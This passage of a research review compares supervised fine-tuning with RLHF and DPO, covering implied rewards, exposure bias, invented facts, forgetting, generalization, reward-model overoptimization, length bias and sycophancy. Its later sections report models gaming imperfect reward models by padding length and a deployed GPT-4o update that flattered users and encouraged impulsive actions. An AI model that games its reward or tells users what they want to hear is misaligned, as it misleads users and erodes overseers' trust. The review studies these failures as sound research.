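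Their alternative explanation is that implied rewards depend more on wording. When training raises the score of one response, a separate reward model also raises the scores of responses with similar internal representations, which tend to have similar meanings. An implied reward depends on the exact tokens, so a paraphrase of a good response can lose reward. In one experiment, models learned to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. On paraphrases of those responses, separate reward models ranked the pairs correctly every time, while implied rewards did so about 2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

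The difference was smaller on realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how often each ranked a pair correctly:

| Test pairs | Separate reward model (%) | Implied reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Paraphrased or translated UltraFeedback pairs | 66.5 | 60.2 |
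| Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

The implied rewards did better on math and code, so a separate reward model isn't always the better judge of unfamiliar material.

These results weaken one piece of Swamy and colleagues' evidence for their hypothesis, because implied rewards can be inaccurate even when learning to write responses isn't difficult. But as Razin and colleagues point out, a generation-verification gap may still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, though dependence on wording could also explain it.

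### When a simple reward takes less data

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) gives a mathematical example in which learning a simple reward takes fewer comparisons than DPO. The true reward depends on only $k$ of a response's $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model fitted to use few features has an error of roughly $k \log d / n$, ignoring constants and minor factors. DPO's error is at least on the order of $d/n$, because rewriting the reward in terms of a policy can hide that only a few features matter. If 10 features out of 10,000 matter, $k \log d$ is about 92, so DPO could need around a hundred times as much data.

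This is the kind of advantage that Swamy and colleagues propose, but the researchers explicitly trained the reward model to search for a small number of features. Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis still assumes that ordinary neural network training has the same effect.

Shi and colleagues also drop the assumption that the models can represent what they are supposed to learn. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, the better method then depends on which model falls short:

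| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

If judging is simpler than writing, the lower-left case is plausible, where the reward model is good enough but the policy isn't. RLHF then finds the best available policy, while DPO may settle on a worse one. This advantage persists with more data, unlike the one Swamy and colleagues describe. In the upper-right case, the loss of information hurts RLHF because it optimizes a faulty reward, while DPO can still learn directly from the comparisons.

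### Human labels or the policy's own responses

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo et al., 2026) describes the choice between DPO and RLHF as a trade-off between human labels on old responses and a reward model's predicted labels on the policy's current responses.

One experiment compared DPO with RLHF (using GRPO) on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. As DPO moved the policy further from the reference model, its implied reward kept getting better at predicting held-out human choices, but the policy's win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. With RLHF, reward and win rate rose together throughout the run. An inability to rank responses probably doesn't explain DPO's decline, because its implied reward was still becoming more accurate. More likely, learning to rank the responses in the dataset had stopped improving the policy's own responses, which suggests that fresh samples from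 the policy matter after all.

While both policies were still close to the reference model, DPO had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence. This is the result to expect from the information argument, since human labels should be more informative than a reward model's predictions as long as the policy's responses resemble the ones people judged.

He and colleagues also found that a separate reward model may not be necessary. Their method, Ultra-DPO, trains on the human comparisons with DPO while using the policy's own implied reward to score its new responses. It outperformed both DPO and RLHF on several benchmarks. Swamy and colleagues had earlier found a weaker effect: a DPO policy's summaries improved when its own implied reward picked the best of several, though a separate reward model picked better ones. An implied reward is as complicated as the policy it comes from, so these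 gains can't come from restricting the search to simple rewards.

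## Does imitation cause invented facts, forgetting or weak generalization?

Imitation can contribute to all three, mostly when a model learns from text it wouldn't have written itself. This limits how much these problems can explain about SFT on preferred responses, because in AlpacaFarm, the closest comparison with RLHF, the model trained on preferred responses it had generated itself. Most of the recent evidence on forgetting and generalization also comes from math problems, where a program checks the answers without using human preferences.

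### Exposure bias

SFT trains a model to continue correct text, but when used, the model must continue its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. It might explain why RLHF does better, since in reinforcement learning the model trains on text it has just written.

The idea comes from imitation learning. A car that copies a good driver sees few examples of how to steer back from the edge of the road, because good drivers rarely end up there. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic result. If an imitator makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in situations the expert would reach, it can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where it keeps making more.

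For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1% and the model never recovers from its first mistake, it averages 4.9 mistakes in 100 tokens and 18.8 in 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. A model that always recovered immediately would average 0.1 mistakes in 100 tokens and 0.2 in 200.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, DAgger, lets the imitator act, asks the expert what to do in each situation that comes up, and adds the answers to the training data. If the expert can recover cheaply from any mistake, the number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to $T$. RLHF resembles DAgger in that it trains on the learner's own output, but it gives a score for the whole response and doesn't supply a better next token. (On-policy distillation is closer to DAgger, because a teacher model does supply one.)

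### Does log loss avoid the problem?

The quadratic bound assumes that training counts mistakes step by step. SFT minimizes log loss instead, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this changes the result. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

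Here $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $n$ is the number of training sequences, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses from. Sequence length doesn't appear in the formula. If a judge scores each complete response between 0 and 1, then $R$ is 1, and the guarantee is as good for long responses as for short ones.

The proof compares whole sequences. The chance that the imitator and the expert differ somewhere in a sequence is the same whichever of them is writing it, so a bound on that chance for the expert's text also applies to the imitator's. A sequence that differs loses at most $R$ in reward, no matter how many mistakes follow the first. Log loss keeps the chance of a difference small at any length because a longer sequence, though it gives the model more chances to go wrong, also contains more tokens to learn from.

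The result requires a model that uses the same weights at every position, as transformers do, and can represent the expert exactly. If the expert's replies to the same prompt vary, as people's can, the gap shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. Length still doesn't matter if the total reward stays within a fixed range. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, having the expert correct the learner's own attempts can't improve these guarantees.

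Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training neural networks to imitate other neural networks. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, imitation got no worse as the tasks got longer. But in the test closest to language, where transformers had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, the imitators' errors grew with length. The researchers attribute this to the expert, which needed a more complicated network for longer sequences.

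If the model can't represent the expert, the length problem can return. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Even when some available model is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the target, next-token training can produce a model whose error is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ times the number of tokens. No loss that sums separate terms for each token can avoid this in general, including the losses in DAgger-style methods. A method that scores whole sequences can avoid it in principle, but the one they analyze takes too much computation to use. RLHF also scores whole sequences, although their theorems don't cover it.

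### Measured errors

Sequence-level training slowed the build-up of errors in an experiment outside language. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) examines a model that generates streams of trading messages. Over 500 messages, the pretrained model's divergence from real data grew 3.1-fold. Further training with a critic, a second network that evaluates whole sequences, cut the accumulated excess divergence by 26%. More training with the likelihood loss did not slow the growth. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the critic compared the output with real data and did not use human preferences.

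Errors in generated text don't necessarily accumulate steadily. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the common calculation that assumes every token has the same independent chance of being wrong. A transformer can attend to everything it has written, and error rates sometimes fall partway through a sequence.

How far an error spreads also depends on the architecture. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, compared Pythia models, which are transformers, with Mamba models, which process context differently but trained on the same text with the same kind of loss. The researchers planted a false statement in a 31-line text and asked about it. At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the falsehood 95.5% of the time and Mamba 76.3%. (The prompt told both models to answer only from the text, so repeating the falsehood was not exactly a mistake.)

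Exposure bias is a poor explanation for the AlpacaFarm results. The preferred responses came from the starting model, so the mismatch between the training text and the model's own output was about as small as it can be with a fixed dataset, yet SFT still performed much worse than PPO. Exposure bias is a more plausible explanation when people or much stronger models write the responses, especially if the trained model is too small to imitate those responses well.

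### Imitating answers the model doesn't know

A model may also invent facts because SFT rewards it for giving answers that it hasn't learned. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk that The Decoder summarized. In his view, a pretrained model already contains a store of facts, and fine-tuning on a small dataset mostly teaches it how to use them. Suppose the dataset includes the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If that fact is already in the model's store, the model learns to answer from the store. But if the dataset also includes a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off movie, and the model has never encountered the answer, "Solo", training on this correct answer rewards the model for producing a title that isn't in its store.

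Annotators can't avoid this by being careful, because they don't know which facts the model knows. Copying a stronger model has the same problem. According to Schulman, a small model that imitates ChatGPT's answers learns to follow instructions but also learns to make things up more often. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, adds that the small model may copy the stronger model's refusals and say "I don't know" when it does know.

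A reward can depend on whether the model's own answer is right. Goldberg suggests a high reward for correct answers, a lower one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for wrong answers. Suppose these are +1, 0 and −3. If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected reward for answering is $p - 3(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 75%. The best policy is to answer when the model's confidence is above that threshold and abstain otherwise. SFT has no such threshold, because its loss depends only on whether the model reproduces the answer in the data.

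Reinforcement learning alone can't teach a model to say "I don't know" if the model never writes it, because it never gets a reward for doing so. Schulman and Goldberg both suggest starting with SFT on examples that express doubt, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to express it. Goldberg also counts any method that uses an external score as reinforcement learning, so the argument would favor expert iteration over plain SFT as much as it favors PPO.

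### Does new knowledge make models invent more?

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested the first half of the argument. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer factual questions from memory and varied the share of training examples whose answers were new to the model. The models learned new facts much more slowly than facts consistent with what they already knew. They did eventually learn the new facts, and their tendency to give false answers rose linearly with the number they learned.

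The models in this study learned the new answers but became less reliable about facts they had known before. This answers an objection to Schulman's account that readers raised in the comments on Goldberg's essay. They argued that if fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, it should simply add "Solo" to the facts the model knows, as pretraining would.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes two possible mechanisms from later research. In the first, a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar questions in its training data, so it answers confidently if those responses were confident. In the second, newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. If the imitation mechanism is right, SFT could also teach a model to abstain, provided developers could identify the unfamiliar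 questions and change their target answers to expressions of doubt.

A test by Sadi and colleagues also points to missing knowledge as the source of many errors. They took 111 answers from three instruction-tuned models in which one wrong fact had led to further false claims. Replacing the first wrong fact with the correct one cut the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%, but replacing it with a different wrong fact worked about as well. When asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right in only 2 of the 111 cases. So the models had mostly lacked the correct fact from the start, whereas exposure bias might suggest that they had learned it but were thrown off by an early mistake.

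None of these experiments compares SFT with RLHF. In the best-known comparison, the InstructGPT results, the SFT models invented facts less often than the RLHF models, as readers of Goldberg's essay pointed out. Another reader replied that this held only for the largest model. But Ouyang and colleagues measured this on tasks where the answer should come from a text in the prompt, while Schulman's argument is about answering from memory.

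The argument for rewards also depends on the reward tracking the truth, and human preferences may not track it. Schulman acknowledges that labelers often lack the information to check a claim, and that RLHF relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right". If labelers can't tell a confident invention from a correct answer, both get the same reward, and the reward doesn't favor abstaining over inventing. The Bradley–Terry reward difference also measures how consistently judges choose against an error, not how serious the error is.

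In SFT on preferred responses, the knowledge mismatch depends largely on who wrote the responses. It could be large with UltraFeedback, because stronger models wrote many of its responses. When the model being trained wrote both responses, the preferred one can't contain a fact that only another author knew. It can still contain a lucky guess or an invention that the judge failed to notice, but these errors can affect RLHF too, since it learns from the same judge's choices.

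### Forgetting after SFT

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the training data don't cover, and SFT often does more damage than reinforcement learning. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two base models on the same math dataset, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning. SFT imitated a teacher's complete reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own solutions and got a reward only for a correct final answer. The table shows percentages on two math tests and five tests of other knowledge:

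| Test | Qwen3-4B: base | SFT | RL | Qwen2.5-7B: base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
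| HeadQA | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |

SFT and reinforcement learning both helped with math. On the other five tests, the 7B model's average fell from 54% to 41% after SFT and rose to 56% after reinforcement learning. Most of the fall came from CommonsenseQA, where the score dropped by 47.5 points.

A drop that large may not mean that the model lost the knowledge, because some of these scores probably reflect how well a model answers in the format the test expects. The untrained 4B model got 78.5% on SciQ but did no better on CommonsenseQA than the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

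Shi and colleagues looked for changes inside the models using sparse crosscoders, which are networks that describe the internal activity of several models with one shared list of features, showing which features belong to which model. The base and trained models shared most features, but SFT added many new ones and dropped others, while reinforcement learning made fewer and milder changes. The features most specific to SFT appeared early in training and mostly stayed, whereas the leading features in reinforcement learning kept changing until late in training.

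They then looked for features behind the improvement, using questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right. They found 50 features in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model that were more active after reinforcement learning on all five non-math tests. Switching these features off made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of those questions. Strengthening them in the base models fixed 13% to 56% of the wrong answers.

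The interventions are less conclusive than they look because, on questions chosen this way, any disturbance can only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. On a four-option test, a disturbance that made the base model pick a different option at random would correct a third of its wrong answers. The larger effects, such as the 7B model's 56% on SciQ, are harder to explain this way.

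The experiment also doesn't isolate the training objective, although Shi and colleagues say it does. Both methods used the same problems, but SFT trained the model on a teacher's text, while reinforcement learning trained it on its own. The teacher's style alone could account for many of the new features.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and its starting model predicts how much the model forgets. Many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning on the model's own samples tends to find one with a small divergence. SFT can end up much further from the starting model, because its target is whatever distribution the training text came from.

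By this explanation, SFT on preferred responses should cause less forgetting than RLHF when the reference model generates both responses in each pair. Even perfect SFT on the winners stays much closer to the reference model than RLHF models usually do. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to be why SFT does worse in that setting. RLHF does cause some forgetting. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on public language benchmarks and mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning to limit the loss. One version of Llama 2 also got worse at rhyming.

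### Does SFT only memorize?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that SFT improves a model mainly on problems like those in its training data, while reinforcement learning also helps with new kinds of problems. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems and tested it on other math problems and on twelve tests of general reasoning, including science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average math score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the general score from 33.8 to 43.8. It used no KL penalty, so an explicit penalty can't explain why the improvement carried over to general reasoning. For SFT, the researchers first used one correct solution per problem, from either a larger model, Qwen3-14B, or the model trained with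 reinforcement learning. Both versions did about as well as reinforcement learning on math but worse on general reasoning. Solutions from the reinforcement learning model worked better than those from the larger model, and a mixture with 30% from the larger model worked best.

This comparison was uneven because reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem, both right and wrong. Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the SFT data to about 39,000 correct solutions, the number produced during reinforcement learning, and SFT came close to reinforcement learning on general reasoning. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match the total number of attempts, closed the remaining gap. The incorrect solutions may have helped because they contain many correct steps. When 90% of the SFT data came from the reinforcement learning model and 10% from the larger model, SFT did better than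 reinforcement learning.

The advantage was negligible on a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where the best SFT mixture scored 42.6 on general reasoning and reinforcement learning scored 42.5. SFT on the larger model's solutions alone scored 39.7. The SFT loss can evidently produce a model that generalizes well, but the best data in both experiments came partly from a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

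Some of the apparent failure to generalize may again come from answer format. After training on one solution per problem from Qwen3-14B, the SFT model scored 1.1 on MMLU-Pro. Guessing gives about 10 on that test, so lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain the score. On ACPBench, a planning test, the same model scored 45.3, almost twice the base model's 23.3.

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. They had another model label the method in each solution and found 138 methods, most of them uncommon. Models trained on larger datasets used the rare methods more often on new tasks and solved more problems with them. Rare examples in the training data were useful here, although the usual explanation for SFT's weakness treats them as a burden. But the researchers counted a method as covered only if it appeared at least 100 times, so a larger dataset covers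 more methods almost by definition. It also contains more of everything else, which could explain the improvement instead.

A proof about a one-layer transformer supports the argument. In this model, reinforcement learning generalizes to every method, while SFT generalizes only to methods that are common enough in its data. In the proof, reinforcement learning ends up giving nearly equal probability to all the correct answers to a question. However, GX-Chen and colleagues found that language models often settle on one answer.

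These results concern tasks with checkable answers. The checker matters because it shows whether each new solution is correct, which a reward model trained on a fixed set of human comparisons can't do. For human preferences, the most direct evidence comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They found that in summarization and instruction-following, RLHF generalized better than SFT to new inputs, especially those very different from the training data, but made the outputs much less varied. However, they compared successive stages of the standard pipeline, so the RLHF models had also learned from preference data that the SFT models never used.

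## When does supervised fine-tuning match or beat RLHF?

SFT can match or beat RLHF when the responses it imitates come from a much better writer than the model being trained. SFT also avoids a problem specific to RLHF, in which optimizing against an imperfect reward model eventually makes responses worse. But when the model itself generated the responses in the preference pairs, SFT avoids this problem mostly because it changes the model very little.

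### A thousand good examples

Some researchers favor SFT because they think a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. If it is true, a small set of good examples should be enough.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts and responses. Most came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and the researchers wrote 200 of the responses. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's response or called it a tie 65% of the time against the RLHF-trained Davinci003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's response the other 57% of the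 time.

LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, an older dataset. In tests with a 7B model, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale, but training on up to 16 times as many filtered answers made no difference.

These results show that SFT can produce a good assistant, but they don't compare it with RLHF on equal terms. The rival models had different base models and training data, and nobody trained LIMA further with RLHF. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak response, which is the kind of failure the long-tail explanation predicts.

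LIMA still learned from human preferences. For each of its 400 Stack Exchange questions, it used the top answer, which needed a score of at least 10 from the site's users. Users had ranked those answers above others written by people, which is a much stronger filter than choosing the better of two samples from the model.

Later evidence on dataset size is mixed. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) likewise found that SFT on 10% of their prompts worked almost as well as SFT on all of them. But in the math experiments by Hou and colleagues, SFT needed tens of thousands of solutions to match reinforcement learning on general reasoning.

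### When the teacher is as good as the judge

Sharma, Keh and colleagues studied a common way to train open models in which an AI replaces human judges. GPT-3.5 generates the responses for SFT, and the stronger GPT-4 then judges pairs of responses for preference training. Any gain from preference training could therefore come from GPT-4 being the stronger model rather than from the change of method.

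To separate the two, they trained several base models on prompts from ShareGPT, a public dataset with GPT-3.5's responses. The standard recipe used SFT on 10% of the prompts and then DPO on the other 90%. Each DPO pair contained one response from GPT-3.5 and one from the model. The alternative was SFT alone, on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' responses with Davinci003's.

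The standard recipe beat SFT on GPT-3.5's responses, by more than 10 points for most base models. But SFT on GPT-4's responses matched or beat the standard recipe for every base model. The pattern was the same when Claude was both teacher and judge. When GPT-4 also wrote the responses for the standard recipe, the preference stage added little or nothing. This is surprising because DPO had trained on the preferences of the same judge that scored the models.

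As noted earlier, SFT and DPO share a target at $\beta = 1$ when the reference model generates only the rejected responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* contains a related theorem that DPO approximates SFT on the preferred responses when those responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current model.

The experiment is a limited test of RLHF because it used DPO on a fixed batch of pairs. Sharma, Keh and colleagues also warn against applying the result to human feedback. A person can often recognize a detailed, well-informed answer without having the time or knowledge to write one, so the demonstrations people write may be worse than the answers they prefer. For an AI, writing an answer may even cost less than comparing two, because a comparison requires reading both.

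They illustrate why it matters who writes the responses with a simulation that has 100 possible responses. The teacher's responses are typically around the 80th percentile in quality and the student's around the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's responses. The other is the RLHF optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, using a reward model fitted to 500,000 pairs from the student. The imitator's output is more spread out, as the forward-KL explanation predicts. Its average reward is still higher, because the student's pairs contain too few excellent responses for RLHF to reinforce.

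In the three-response example, suppose the reference model gives the excellent response A only once in a million times, while a stronger writer gives A 60% of the time, B 35% and C 5%. If a judge picks between two of the stronger writer's drafts, perfect SFT on the winners gives A 82% of the time. The RLHF optimum for the reference model with $\beta = 1$ gives A about 0.003% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ would raise this figure, but the policy would need about a million samples to produce A once.

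### When RLHF goes too far

Stiennon and colleagues saw that optimizing too long against a reward model can make responses worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, which they call overoptimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimized a policy against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored it.

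Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to each reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and is gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

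Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 win rates replace gold rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a result that the rise and fall in true reward is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among samples, including best-of-$n$.

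Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

This formula comes from a model in which rewards follow a bell curve, and it fit experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that letting $K$ grow much beyond $\log M$ brings little benefit. More data also helps slowly, since going from 100 to 100 million comparisons only doubles the achievable gain.

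A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't reliably predict how well it will work as a training signal. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models that reason in writing before giving a score did better on fixed tests than ones that don't, but were usually worse as training signals. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among the best responses is what matters, because an optimized policy ends up producing responses like those.

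When the pairs come from the reference model, SFT on the preferred responses avoids overoptimization because it has no learned reward to exploit and stays at the low-divergence end of Gao and colleagues' curves, but it also gives up most of the possible improvement. It can at best match best-of-2 sampling (KL divergence 0.19), whose average gain is 0.56 standard deviations if rewards are normally distributed. Under Aouad and colleagues' model, a policy with that divergence can gain at most 0.62 standard deviations, while a divergence of 10 allows up to 4.5 if there is enough data.

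### Length

Length is the clearest example of a reward model exaggerating a mild preference. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained LLaMA 7B models with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (dialogue). They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on length. Simulated judges compared both versions with the starting SFT model:

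| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal lengths | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate of PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

In WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet PPO more than doubled the length of answers. Almost none of the reward gain remained when Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length. They attribute this to the reward models, which learned little from most pairs and became confident mainly on those where the longer answer had won.

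Length doesn't fully explain the win rates. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples from the SFT model won only 48% of the time, although these answers were longer than those from PPO that rewarded only length. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discourages padding and repetition, so the policy has to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

The study didn't train a model on the preferred responses alone, but the first row of the table allows an estimate of how much this would increase response length. If the two responses in a pair differ by 100 tokens on average, and the size of the difference doesn't affect which one wins, the winners are about 6 tokens longer than the average response in WebGPT, 10 in Stack and 13 in RLCD. Perfect SFT on the winners would reproduce only this small increase.

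SFT doesn't protect against length bias when the responses come from elsewhere, because the model also learns to match their length. Zhou and colleagues discarded Stack Exchange answers shorter than 1,200 characters, so judges' preference for long answers may have helped LIMA too.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by endorsing a false belief. To look for its origin, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labeled the responses for 23 features, and a regression model predicted people's choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, though people also favored truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about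 6 percentage points. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a narrower effect in three datasets. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

Even a small bias can have a large effect after RLHF. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that the RLHF optimum is more sycophantic than the starting model exactly when agreeing with a false belief is positively correlated with exponentiated reward. If the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, RLHF has almost no sycophancy to amplify.

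SFT picks up less of the judges' bias than RLHF does. Suppose half of a model's responses agree with a user's mistake, and judges choose agreement over correction 56% of the time. SFT that perfectly fits the chosen responses raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 53%. A reward model trained on the same choices gives agreement a reward 0.24 higher than correction. The optimal RLHF policy then agrees 56% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 92% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

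Experiments partly support this. In the OLMo 3 study described earlier, SFT on the preferred responses increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Blank and colleagues also trained 15 models with DPO on responses from different pairs of writers. The log of the ratio between the two writers' rates of sycophancy explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. But when Sharma, Tong and colleagues optimized responses against an ordinary preference model, the one used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

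SFT can also make a model sycophantic without any preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on successive checkpoints of three open models. After SFT, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine cases. For OLMo 3 7B, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under pressure rose from 60.5% to 63.8% after DPO, a far smaller change than Blank and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations, which may have left less room for DPO to raise that share. Their SFT checkpoints were trained on general instruction data, so the study doesn't test SFT on preferred responses.

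The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish separate tests of each change.

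SFT on the responses that users liked would probably have reproduced their preference for agreement without amplifying it as much. But it would also have lacked a reward that discourages sycophancy, which OpenAI's main signal apparently provided. Shapira and colleagues propose adding a penalty on agreement to RLHF, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level.

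### Conditions that favor each method

The quality of the available responses matters most. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* varied the preferred and rejected responses separately and found that the quality of the preferred ones affected the result much more. If a stronger model can write the preferred responses, SFT may capture most of the benefit, as it did with GPT-4's responses. According to Jiang and colleagues, SFT is also necessary when the model rarely produces a good response by itself.

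SFT is also a reasonable choice when good responses are already common, as in Tajwar and colleagues' Mode Length task, where it did about as well as DPO. It has an advantage when developers need varied output, because RLHF reduced diversity in Kirk and colleagues' experiments. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model may not be worth training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

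RLHF has the advantage when people can recognize better responses than they can write, and when the preference pairs come from the model itself, as in AlpacaFarm. But it needs a reward model that stays accurate as the policy changes. Jiang and colleagues report that SFT followed by reinforcement learning typically gives the best results when developers can train a reliable reward model.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) shows that preference training can improve a model even when the preferred responses are weak, as long as they are better than the rejected ones. The model would gain little from imitating the preferred responses.

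## Can supervised training be changed to close the gap?

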